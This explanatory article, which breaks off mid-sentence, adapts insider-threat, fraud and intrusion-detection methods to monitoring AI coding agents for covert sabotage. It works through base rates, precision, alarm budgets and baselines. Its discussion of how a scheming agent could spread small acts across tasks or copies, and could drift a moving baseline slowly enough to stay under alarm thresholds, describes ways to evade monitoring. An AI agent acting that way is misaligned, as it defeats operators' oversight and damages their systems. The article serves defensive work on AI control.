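# Detecting slow, distributed sabotage by AI agents with insider-threat and fraud methods

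## The problem and the three fields that have faced it

Slow, distributed sabotage is deliberate damage divided into small acts across time, tasks or actors, so that each act looks ordinary on its own. People have long done this to employers, banks and enemy states, and an AI agent, meaning a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, might do it too. A scheming agent is one that secretly pursues aims its operators would reject. A control protocol is a set of checks meant to limit the harm an AI agent can do even if it is scheming. The simplest check examines one action at a time and blocks the bad ones, but an agent can evade it by keeping every action small enough. Security teams, counterintelligence offices and banks faced the same problem with people decades ago.

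The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, went to court in 2010 over a card fraud that shows the pattern clearly. The fraudsters held a large stock of card numbers and typically billed each card once. The FTC put the charges at between 20 cents and $10, and the total at more than $10 million. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* gives a fuller count of 1.35 million cards and $9.5 million over about four years, or roughly $7 a card. Cardholders noticed only 78,724 of the charges, and about 94 percent went uncontested. These are allegations from a complaint, and no court had ruled on them. The only defendants the agency could name were 16 shell companies.

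The fraudsters got past several checks, each of which examined a single charge or merchant. Fraud software scores each charge, but an analyst at the research firm Gartner told the reporter that most such systems would not detect anything under $10. Cardholders read their statements, but few will dispute a small charge from something called "Adele Services", and those who called the number on the bill found it disconnected or reached a recording. Payment processors vet each merchant that applies for an account. The group still opened 116 accounts, 110 of them with one processor, by giving each fake merchant a real company's tax number and a virtual office near that company's address. They logged in to the processors' websites from internet addresses near those offices.

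Tightening the rule on single charges would not have helped much. A bank that lets charges under $10 through without review limits its loss on each charge but not its total loss. A thief who wants $9.5 million needs about a million such charges. Cutting the limit to $1 would force the thief to make ten times as many, but the bank's staff would then have to examine every honest payment above $1, including those at soda machines and parking meters. The evidence linking the charges lay outside any single charge. Money from more than 100 merchant accounts went into the bank accounts of 16 dummy corporations, and debit cards on those bank accounts paid for the phone lines, websites and virtual offices.

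### Slow and distributed are separate things

The card fraud was both slow (four years) and distributed (over a hundred merchant accounts and over a million victims), but sabotage can have only one of these traits.

A contract programmer at Siemens carried out slow sabotage alone. From about 2014 to May 2016, he put logic bombs, hidden instructions that break a program after a set date, into programs he had designed for the company. Siemens could not find the cause of the failures and called him in to repair them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, in *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). Each failure passed for an ordinary bug, and nobody detected a pattern in two years of breakdowns. He was exposed by chance in May 2016, when a program broke while he was out of town and he had to give Siemens staff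 the password, according to SecurityWeek, which relayed court reporting by Law360 and described the programs as spreadsheets for managing orders.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, may have been designed to work slowly. The security researcher Ralph Langner thought the attackers could have done far more damage but chose "continuous periodical choking instead" (Help Net Security, *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*). He speculated that they held back because breaking many centrifuges at once would have alerted the operators.

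Distributed sabotage does not require patience, because each participant needs to do only a little damage, and only once. During the Second World War, Allied planners encouraged ordinary workers in occupied Europe to commit thousands of small acts of damage and to hide them among the mistakes and delays that occur in every workplace.

Slow sabotage and distributed sabotage defeat different defences. A detector that examines each day separately will miss slow sabotage even when one person does all of it. Keeping a long-term record of each person fixes that, but it won't catch a hundred people who each act once. Distributing sabotage is hard for humans because they must recruit accomplices and communicate with them, and accomplices may confess. Copies of one AI model start with the same dispositions, so they might divide up the sabotage without exchanging a message.

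### Behaviour analytics

Behaviour analytics began with accounting records. The consultant James P. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) for a customer whose computers already logged every job, mainly for billing. The customer kept several years of these logs on tape, and the summaries went mostly to data-processing staff. Anderson proposed giving security officers their own tools for reading the logs. He assumed that the logs would show a user's habits, such as hours worked, session length, and the files and programs used, so software could establish "normal" ranges for each user and report departures from them.

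Anderson classified people who misuse computers by how hard they were to catch. A masquerader works under somebody else's name and password, which adds to the real owner's use and should show up as odd hours or unusual volume. A legitimate user who misuses authorized access may add no extra use. The clandestine user is the hardest to catch, because they control the machine well enough to keep their actions out of the logs. Anderson wrote that small amounts of misuse by legitimate users "would not be detected under any circumstance", and gave trivial examples such as printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two extra records. But somebody who extracts two extra records every day for a year takes more than 700, without ever taking more than two in a day.

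Others soon built on the idea. According to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, the US Navy funded a prototype at the research institute SRI in 1985 that was the first to combine statistics with fixed rules. The timeline dates Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which gave the field its basic mechanics, to 1986. In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, Lunt (1988) argued that auditing is the last line of defence because no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority.

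The commercial descendant is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that monitors activity logs, learns how each user, account or machine normally acts, and scores departures from that behaviour. Alarms go to the organisation's security analysts, who decide whether to investigate. The field still struggles to find real misuse without overwhelming the analysts with false alarms, because insiders try to look normal and each user's normal behaviour keeps changing. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) judged in *Rising From the Ashes* that both rule-based and learned systems still produce "far more false positives than analysts can review".

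### Government insider-threat programs

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access uses it to cause harm. The US government's present system for countering insider threats dates from October 2011, when President Obama signed Executive Order 13587. The White House traced the order to the work of a committee set up after WikiLeaks published leaked US government documents. The order requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a program to detect and prevent insider threats. It also gave a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence a year to write minimum standards, which came out in November 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reprints the order and the standards. The official definition of the threat includes espionage, leaks and "the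 loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities", which covers sabotage.

These programs collect far more than logs. On classified networks, the required software can record keystrokes, take screenshots, copy files and capture the full content of email and chat. Program staff also use personnel files, travel records, foreign contacts, financial disclosures and, at agencies that use them, polygraph results. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) justifies collecting so widely on the grounds that "maximum value is gained only when disparate information points are fused together".

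When an alert comes in, staff in a central office, usually called the hub, check whether it is genuine and what explains it. If the concern passes a set threshold, they may open a preliminary inquiry or hand the case to trained investigators. Serious cases go to counterintelligence, an inspector general or the FBI, while lesser ones may end with human resources or an employee-assistance office.

The stated goal is to deter, detect and mitigate, in the hope of reaching people before they do serious harm. This goal is sensible, but success is hard to measure because deterring a leaker produces no case to count. The National Insider Threat Task Force assesses whether an agency meets 26 minimum standards, such as having a responsible senior official, trained staff and monitoring on every classified network, but an agency could meet all 26 and still miss a spy. The task force has assessed more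 than 97 departments and agencies.

One definition used in these programs already covers software. The 2024 guide's glossary for network monitoring defines a user as an individual "or (system) process acting on behalf of an individual", although the 2012 policy defines an insider as a person with authorized access.

### Anti-money-laundering monitoring

Banks took up the problem because the law required them to. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, now administers it. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* gives the aim as protecting the financial system from money laundering, terrorist financing and other crime. The original concern was large cash deposits of criminal profits. A reporting rule for large deposits has the same weakness as a fraud rule for large card charges, since a customer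 can avoid it by splitting the cash into smaller deposits. This practice is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986.

Size alone was therefore a poor guide, and the law moved toward requiring banks to report activity they found suspicious. FinCEN's *BSA Timeline* lists each change with the problem that prompted it. The government created FinCEN in 1990 because financial investigations lacked analysts and resources. In 1992, Congress required banks to supply more information on suspicious transactions because investigators needed it. Freis recalled in *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr., Director, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* that the new suspicious activity report replaced an older criminal referral form.

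Banks today start with transaction monitoring, an automated search of payments for signs of money laundering. Staff investigate the alerts, and if one still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), called an STR in some countries, with the authorities. The bank does not have to prove a crime, because that job belongs to investigators outside the bank. FinCEN also puts agencies in touch when their investigators are running similar searches. Freis counted more than 1,000 such occasions in one year.

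In anti-money-laundering work, success means giving investigators information they can use. This is a looser standard than catching launderers, and a bank may never learn whether its report mattered.

So the three fields measure success differently. Researchers in behaviour analytics can count how many known intrusions their software flagged, an insider-threat program can show which standards it meets, and a bank can count its reports. A good result on one of these measures is little evidence of a good result on the others.

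### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

Comparing detectors takes a few terms, which are easiest to see in a table of counts. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 tasks and 20 of them are malicious (the numbers are made up):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are in fact malicious: 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent.

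The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious cases that raise an alarm. Here it is 15 of 20, or 75 percent.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, 49 of 980, or 5 percent.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 15 of 64, about 23 percent.

Lift is the percentage of flagged cases that are malicious divided by the percentage of all cases that are malicious. Here, 23 percent divided by 2 percent gives a lift of nearly 12.

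People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the first is 5 percent and the second is 77 percent. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguishes them in his formulas. He writes the false-positive rate as P(A|¬I), the probability of an alarm given no intrusion, and precision as P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, which he calls the "Bayesian detection rate". In one place, though, he mistakenly writes "a 50% false alarm rate" to mean that half the alarms are false. Precision is the rate that matters most to an analyst reviewing alarms, but vendors and papers may report only the true-positive and false-positive rates, and calculating precision from those also requires the base rate.

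### A firm with 2,000 coding agents

The calculations that follow use an invented example. A software firm runs 2,000 AI coding agents, and each finishes 50 tasks a day. Together they finish 100,000 tasks a day, 10 of which are quietly sabotaged. Nobody has measured a rate of sabotage like this in a real firm.

"Quietly" means that the code runs and the tests pass. An agent might loosen a permission check or drop a log entry that an investigator would later want. Many of the other 99,990 tasks contain honest mistakes, some of them identical to the sabotage, so finding a flaw does not show whether it was deliberate.

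The base rate is 1 in 10,000 if the firm counts tasks. If it counts agents, the rate depends on how the sabotage is spread, which the firm does not know. If ten agents each spoil one task in a day, the rate is 1 in 200. If one agent spoils all ten, the rate is 1 in 2,000, but a fifth of that agent's work that day is bad. After 30 days at the same pace, the firm has 300 sabotaged tasks among 3 million.

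## Working out how many alarms will be false

Bayes' theorem, a standard rule of probability, gives a detector's precision from the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Write I for a malicious case and A for an alarm. Malicious cases that raise an alarm make up P(I) × P(A|I) of all cases, which is the base rate times the detection rate. Innocent cases that raise an alarm make up P(¬I) × P(A|¬I), the innocent share times the false-positive rate. Every alarm comes from one group or the other, so precision is the malicious part divided by the total:

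P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

When malicious cases are rare, P(¬I) is close to 1, so the innocent part of the total is almost equal to the false-positive rate. If that rate is much larger than the base rate, most alarms will be false however good the detection rate is. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

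His 1999 paper applied the formula to a small computer network with a couple of dozen users, which he estimated could log a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. That makes 20 malicious records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001), or about 66 percent. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 percent. The detection rate matters much less. A detector that misses 30 percent of intrusions but keeps the false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 still has a precision of 58 percent.

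Axelsson guessed both the figure of two intrusions a day and the level of precision that a security officer would accept. In the journal version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he wrote that nobody had run experiments on the acceptable level in computer security. He relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. The arithmetic is certain, but his requirement of a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 also depends on this claim about how many false alarms people will tolerate.

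### The same sum for the coding agents

The firm with 2,000 coding agents has 10 sabotaged tasks among 100,000 a day. Suppose its monitor catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The monitor then raises 8 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so 0.8 percent of its alarms are real. The table shows what happens when the firm improves one rate or the other.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
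|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

Cutting false positives a hundredfold makes nearly half the alarms real, while perfect detection barely raises that share. Honest mistakes may make such a cut impossible. If 1 innocent task in 1,000 contains a slip identical to the sabotage, a monitor that reads only the code can't flag the sabotage without also flagging those 100 innocent tasks. Even if it caught all ten sabotaged tasks, at most about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

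The firm also doesn't know the base rate, and a saboteur can lower it. If the agents sabotage one task a day instead of ten, precision in the last row of the table drops from 44 percent to about 7 percent, even though each act is as easy to spot as before. Because copies of one model share dispositions, the true rate could be zero for months and then jump.

A firm can raise the base rate by watching fewer tasks. Suppose 5,000 of the daily tasks touch permissions, logs or passwords, and all ten sabotaged tasks are among them. The original monitor, with its 1 percent false-positive rate, would then raise 8 real alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 14 percent. The US Department of Energy similarly narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. However,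 the monitor would miss any sabotage in the tasks the firm stopped watching.

### What to count

These figures all use the task as the unit that the detector scores and a reviewer then opens. The firm could instead score single events, such as one command or one file edit, or larger units, such as everything an agent did in a day, an agent's whole history, or all the work on one project. The choice changes the base rate, the number of alarms and the work of reviewing each alarm.

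Axelsson treated ten audit records as one event. This doesn't change his base rate, since 20 records in a million is the same fraction as 2 events in 100,000, but it does change the number of false alarms to investigate. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector produces ten false alarms a day if it scores records and one if it scores events.

A false-positive rate means little without its denominator. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) tested a detector at Dropbox for attackers who move from machine to machine inside the company. It raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. They report a false-positive rate of 0.12 percent because they divided by the 2.9 million logins left after they filtered out print jobs and other routine traffic. Dividing the same alarms by all 714 million logins would have given 0.0005 percent.

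For the coding agents, scoring agent-days (the equivalent of user-days) looks attractive. There are only 2,000 agent-days to score each day, so a 1 percent false-positive rate means 20 false alarms instead of 1,000. If ten agents spoil one task each and the monitor still catches 80 percent of them, 8 of its 28 alarms are real, or 29 percent.

But the monitor may not keep the same error rates on the larger unit, because each bad task is now mixed with 49 good ones. Suppose the firm flags an agent whenever any of its tasks raises an alarm. An innocent agent has a 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, chance of completing 50 tasks without a false alarm. The other 40 percent of innocent agents, nearly 800, are falsely flagged each day. Precision is about 1 percent, hardly better than before.

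A larger unit helps when the sabotage is concentrated inside it. If one agent spoils all ten tasks, the monitor flags about eight of them, while a typical innocent agent gets one false alarm every two days. If the firm investigates only agents with four or more flagged tasks in a day, it will almost certainly catch the saboteur but also investigate about three innocent agents, so roughly one alarm in four is real. This assumes that false alarms fall at random, but an agent assigned to unusual code could get many of them. The same rule would almost never catch ten agents that spoil one task each. Scoring whole projects might catch them if all ten were damaging the same program, but a project can contain thousands of tasks and take days to review.

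The length of time each unit covers also matters. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) tested a detector on synthetic office records cut into windows of 12 to 96 hours. Long attacks were easier to find in longer windows. One type of attack lasted only about a day and a half, and the paper left it out of the tests with windows longer than that.

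Since the firm doesn't know how the sabotage is spread, it has good reason to use several units at once. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for logins. Its design scores each login separately and also all the logins from one source over an hour or a day, because an attacker who tries many accounts a few times each is visible only in the total.

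### Setting an alarm budget

The firm can set its alarm threshold to fit the reviewers it has, instead of choosing a false-positive rate and then hiring enough reviewers. If they can handle k alarms a day and the detector scores N cases a day, Ghantasala and colleagues set the threshold at the (1 − k/N) quantile of recent scores, so only the top k/N of cases raise an alarm. Each unit gets its own threshold and its own share of the review capacity.

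Suppose the firm has five reviewers who each work six hours a day, and an alarm takes 20 minutes to check. They can handle 90 alarms a day. With 100,000 tasks, k/N is 0.0009, so the threshold is at the 99.91st percentile. Only ten tasks are sabotaged, so even a perfect ranking would give the reviewers 80 false alarms a day, and precision can't exceed 11 percent. The original monitor's 1,008 alarms would take 336 hours a day to check, which would require 56 reviewers.

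A budget keeps the workload steady even if sabotage slowly becomes more common, because each recalibration raises the threshold and brings the number of alarms back to 90. The firm therefore can't rely on a rising count to reveal the increase, and needs to track how many alarms turn out to be real.

It should also find out how many more attacks it would catch with a larger alarm budget. In the Dropbox test, one part of the detector had a budget of five alarms a day and caught 171 of 180 attacks, all but one of them simulated. Ho and colleagues found that it would have caught all 180 with eleven alarms a day.

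### Why a good ROC curve can hide poor precision

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the alarm threshold falls. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect ranking.

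An area of 0.99 means that a sabotaged task outscores, on average, 99 percent of innocent tasks. The firm has 99,990 innocent tasks a day, so an average of about 1,000 of them outscore a given sabotaged task. The area doesn't reflect this count because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, plot an artificial example with 100 innocent cases for each malicious one. A detection rate of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent give 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones, even though the ROC curve looks excellent. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures.

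The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a worked example closer to insider threats. It assumes 10 spies among 10,000 government employees and a polygraph test with a ROC area of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports for screening. With a threshold that catches 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail the test, and precision is 0.5 percent. With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail and precision rises to 5 percent, but the test catches only 2 of the 10 spies.

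The same results look better when measured by lift. Spies are 5 times as common among employees who fail the looser polygraph test as among all employees, and 49 times as common among those who fail the stricter one. The firm's original monitor has a lift of 79, even though more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. Lift has to be read alongside the detection rate, because the stricter polygraph test has the higher lift but misses most of the spies.

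A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is roughly the average precision. Random scoring gives an area equal to the base rate, instead of the 0.5 it gives under a ROC curve. For the day-and-a-half attack in Beadles and Cain's study, a model trained on all attack types had a ROC area of 0.98 but a precision-recall area of only 0.23. Training on short attacks alone raised the precision-recall area to 0.81, an improvement that barely showed in the ROC area, which rose to 0.996.

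McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive formulas that explain the difference. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen malicious case, FPR(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and E the average over malicious cases:

ROC area = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

Precision-recall area = 1 − P(¬I) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The second formula divides each false-positive rate by the share of all cases that score above t. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so errors there count heavily, whereas the ROC area counts all errors equally.

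McDermott and colleagues reject the common conclusion that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever malicious cases are rare. They argue that the choice depends on how much harm false alarms do compared with misses, and that precision-recall suits cases where false alarms do more. This matters for sabotage because a careful saboteur's tasks will rank low in suspicion. A firm that picks its monitor by precision-recall area may get one that is very good at finding clumsy sabotage but no better than the alternatives at finding careful sabotage.

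Precision-recall figures also depend on the base rate in the test. If a tenth of the tasks in a test are sabotaged, the monitor with 80 percent detection and 1 percent false positives has a precision of 90 percent. In the firm, the same monitor has a precision of only 0.8 percent. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that when there are few malicious cases, the measured curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one. The most useful figure for the firm is probably the detection rate at its own alarm budget, with precision recalculated for several plausible base rates.

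### When a mostly false alarm is worth having

Low precision is tolerable if analysts can dismiss false alarms quickly. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, looked for emails that trick particular employees into revealing their passwords. They had nearly four years of email from a US national laboratory, 370 million messages in all, with fewer than 10 known attacks. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would have meant 370,000 false alarms. They set a budget of 10 alerts a day, and Ho (2017), in slides for the paper, reports that the detector caught 17 of 19 attacks. If it used its whole budget, it raised about 14,000 alerts, so perhaps 1 in 800 was real. Yet one analyst could check a month's alerts in 15 minutes, or about three seconds each. The laboratory's security team already typically handled about 240 alerts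 a day.

Bayes' theorem also shows how much a follow-up check helps. An alarm multiplies the odds that a task is sabotaged by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The firm starts with odds of about 1 to 10,000, and an alarm from its original monitor multiplies them by 80, giving 1 to 125. Suppose a second check of the flagged tasks confirms 90 percent of the sabotaged ones and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the innocent ones. Confirmation then multiplies the odds by another 45, to roughly 1 to 3. Human reviewers would receive about 27 tasks a day, 7 of them sabotaged, but overall detection would fall from 80 to 72 percent.

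The multiplication works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If one program that reads the code flags an accidental bug as sabotage, another may well do the same. A check that uses new evidence, such as the instructions the agent received, is more likely to help. Some alarms have no good follow-up check. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors use weak screening tests when a more accurate test can follow, and that no such test existed for the polygraph. It also warned that suspicion alone can drive skilled people out of security organisations.

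Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, made a broader reply to the base-rate argument, which critics had used against US proposals to search large databases for terrorists. The paper objected that the critics assumed a system that looks at each person once, in isolation, and returns a yes or no. A better system could rank people and then gather more data only on those near the top. In the paper's simulation, such a system reached moderately high accuracy while collecting complete records on about 10 percent of people. The gain came from links between conspirators, so it would vanish for someone acting alone. The paper conceded that a first pass could wrongly flag a whole group of innocent people, all for the same reason, and that the links would then reinforce the error.

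Checking for sabotage is likely to take longer than glancing at an email, because a reviewer who sees a loosened permission check has to find out whether the task called for it. But the firm can repair the flaw without deciding whether the agent meant it, so an alarm that uncovers an honest mistake still has some value. The base-rate argument fully applies only when the firm wants to act against the agent.

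Before making that decision, the firm could also wait for more alarms about the same agent, though the agent can go on doing damage in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models this choice for suspected hackers and derives how long it is best to wait before acting on a signal. In simulations, a simplified version of the waiting rule did better than acting on Bayes' theorem alone or acting after a fixed number of alarms.

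## Recording activity and scoring it against a baseline

A detector's error rates depend on what the organisation records and on what it compares each record with. Some of the fullest public evidence on both choices comes from PRODIGAL, an experimental system that the contractor SAIC (later Leidos) and four universities developed between 2011 and 2016. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored it under its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) program.

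In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) tested their methods on the computer records of about 5,500 employees at an unnamed company, with the employees' identities disguised. Each employee produced about 1,000 recorded actions a day, so the company produced about 5.5 million a day. The researchers treated all of this real activity as innocent. A separate red team run by CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, then added malicious episodes modelled on real cases, assigning them to employees whose normal work fitted the story. These episodes affected about 0.2 percent of users and 0.08 percent of user-days (a user-day is one user's recorded activity on one day). The researchers learned which activity had been added only after they had produced their results.

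### What to record

The records came from SureView, a commercial monitoring program that ran on each employee's workstation. It captured logons, file accesses, emails, instant messages, print jobs, web browsing and the programs each person ran. Logons show when someone worked and on which machines. File records show what someone opened, copied or deleted, and whether a copy went to a removable drive. Messages show who communicates with whom, and records of programs and commands can show that someone switched off antivirus software. Analysts can join these records only if each one identifies the user, the machine and the time.

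The team consulted a retired US intelligence operations officer about what to look for. *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities* (Young, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) sorts insiders' actions by goal (destruction, corruption or theft) and by stage. For example, someone who wants to destroy a system locates its weak points, tries out small insertions, plants the malware and then shifts the blame. The team used these categories to draw up 33 indicators of malicious behaviour. According to the project's final report, *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017), the company's records could support experiments with only 12 of them.

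For software sabotage, the most serious gap was in recording code changes. The team designed more than 300 finer measures, including a count of events on source-code files, but never built them. Even that count would have shown only that somebody touched a program, not what they changed. An agent that deletes a log entry and an agent that fixes a typo may both have edited one line of one file. The firm with 2,000 coding agents would need to keep each change, the instructions that led to it, the commands the agent ran and the test results.

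Monitoring also has to work when the monitored user tries to evade it or tamper with the records. In one of the red team's scenarios, a user bypassed SureView to commit a crime. PRODIGAL gave high scores to the September 2012 version of this scenario, so the evasion evidently left traces. Anderson's clandestine user, who can stay out of the logs, would leave fewer traces. An organisation can make evasion harder by immediately sending each record to a machine that the monitored user cannot alter.

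### Turning events into features

A feature is a number that summarises part of the record. PRODIGAL computed about 100 features from all of a user's events for one day. Some are plain counts, such as the number of files copied to removable drives. Others count distinct items, such as the workstations the user logged on to, or give the time of the first and last event of the day. Another 28 are ratios, such as the share of all file events that involved a removable drive. Ratios help because some people do more of everything. Copying 50 files to a removable drive gives a ratio of 1 percent for an employee with 5,000 file events and 83 percent for one with 60.

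This step reduces 1,000 actions to about 100 numbers and discards the order of events and most of their content. Someone who disables a security program and then edits a file gets the same counts as someone who edits the file first.

Keeping only the features that look important can weaken a detector. Senator and colleagues ranked 83 features by how much they varied across user-days and dropped the 29 that varied least. The ROC area of one of their best detectors fell from 0.970 to 0.793. Those 29 features revealed little individually, but the malicious days contained unusual combinations of them. An analyst who watched only a handful of obvious warning signs would have missed those combinations.

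### Comparing users with themselves and with others

The baseline is the set of records that defines "normal", and the choice of baseline determines what stands out. For example, two hundred file copies in a day might be routine for one employee but very unusual for another.

| Baseline | What it catches | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own past | A sudden change in one person's habits | Someone who misbehaved from the start or changes slowly | An employee who starts a new project |
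| A peer group | Someone whose work differs from that of colleagues in similar jobs | A group that misbehaves together | An employee with a job nobody else does |
| Everyone on the same day | Activity that a company-wide deadline or software update doesn't explain | Misuse that is small beside other people's heavy normal use | A system administrator |

PRODIGAL based its peer groups on official roles in the company's personnel directory, on email patterns that show who actually works together, and on shared resources such as printers. Comparisons with other users can still mislead when someone's job is unusual. Reardon and colleagues noticed that many of the employees who repeatedly ranked as most unusual seemed to be doing the work of system administrators.

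Senator and colleagues tried several baselines and got their best results by ranking each day against the same user's other days. They converted each count to a percentile, so a user's busiest day for printing scored near 100 whether the user printed 10 pages or 10,000. This keeps one enormous value from dominating the score. But every user has a busiest day, so a single high percentile means little, and the detector has to find days when several features are unusual together.

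"Best" here meant the largest area under the ROC curve. In September 2012, one detector had an area of 0.970 when it compared users with their own past and 0.863 when it compared them with everyone else on the same day. But the results in Young and colleagues (2013) favour the same-day baseline for an analyst with limited time. The 500 highest-ranked user-days included 20 malicious ones with the same-day baseline and 3 with the own-past baseline. The own-past baseline did better only further down the ranking, with 72 malicious user-days in the top 5,000, compared with 57 for the same-day baseline.

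Another option is to use several baselines. In a later experiment, the PRODIGAL team split the data by peer group and by working and non-working days, which turned three detectors into 27 variants. Combining the variants greatly improved detection of one scenario and slightly worsened detection of another.

### How slow drift escapes

Habits change, so most systems keep updating their baselines. But Young, Memory and colleagues (2014) warn in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that insiders who turn malicious gradually can create a baseline that makes their misuse look normal. They did not measure the effect, but a simple model shows how large it can be.

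Suppose the software keeps a running average of how many files an employee opens each day, and after each day moves that average a fraction a of the way toward the new count:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × today's count

Suppose the employee now opens d more files each day than the day before. The average rises too, but lags behind. The gap between today's count and the average levels off at d/a, because at that point each update raises the average by a × d/a = d, the same amount the count grows each day. If the alarm threshold is T files above the average, a daily increase smaller than a × T files never sets off the alarm.

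If a = 1/30, which gives the average a memory of about a month, and the threshold is 15 files, the employee can increase the daily count by just under half a file each day indefinitely without raising an alarm. At 0.4 a day, the gap settles at 12, and after a year the employee is opening 146 more files a day than at the start. Real counts vary from day to day, so a real employee would have to stay somewhat further below the threshold.

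A baseline fixed at the start would have raised the alarm on day 38, but it would also raise alarms about every honest employee whose job had changed. Ciocarlie and colleagues describe this as a continuing burden of behavioural monitoring, because analysts who understand the organisation have to keep retuning the models as people's work changes. An organisation can keep both a fixed and a moving baseline and investigate when the difference between them grows. It can also compare the employee with peers, whose habits one person cannot easily shift. This comparison is less useful if the peers all drift together, as copies of one AI model might.

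Sabotage at a steady rate is even harder to detect with an own-past baseline, because there is no change to find. PRODIGAL's own-past baseline compared each day with all of the user's days in that month, including the malicious ones. This worked partly because the inserts were intermittent. In September and October 2012, the affected users had an average of seven or eight malicious days each, which left plenty of innocent days for comparison. If an insider had done the same small damage every working day, such as extracting the extra records Anderson imagined, there would have been no innocent days to compare against, and the damage would have become part of that user's baseline.

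### Indicators, anomalies and scripted scenarios

PRODIGAL used three kinds of detector, which differ in how much their designers assumed about the attack.

An indicator covers one type of activity that investigators already associate with misuse, such as copying files to removable drives. The software compares each count with that day's average across all users and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

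score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.81z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the average. An average count scores 0.5, and a count three standard deviations higher scores 0.996. Indicators are easy to explain to an analyst, but they work only if the insider does what they measure. In the first two test months, the file indicator had ROC areas of 0.88 and 0.87. The web-browsing indicator had areas of 0.48 and 0.51, no better than chance, because the planted insiders hardly used the web.

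Statistical anomaly detectors make no assumption about which activity will be suspicious. They look for rare combinations across all the features. PRODIGAL's most successful one on user-days starts by making fake user-days. It draws each feature separately from the real data, so every individual value is realistic but the combinations are random. Suppose administrators log on to many machines and print little, while office assistants print a great deal on one machine. Some fake days will combine many machines with a great deal of printing. The software then trains a classifier to tell real days from fake ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the classifier's answer gives an estimate of how common a day x is in reality:

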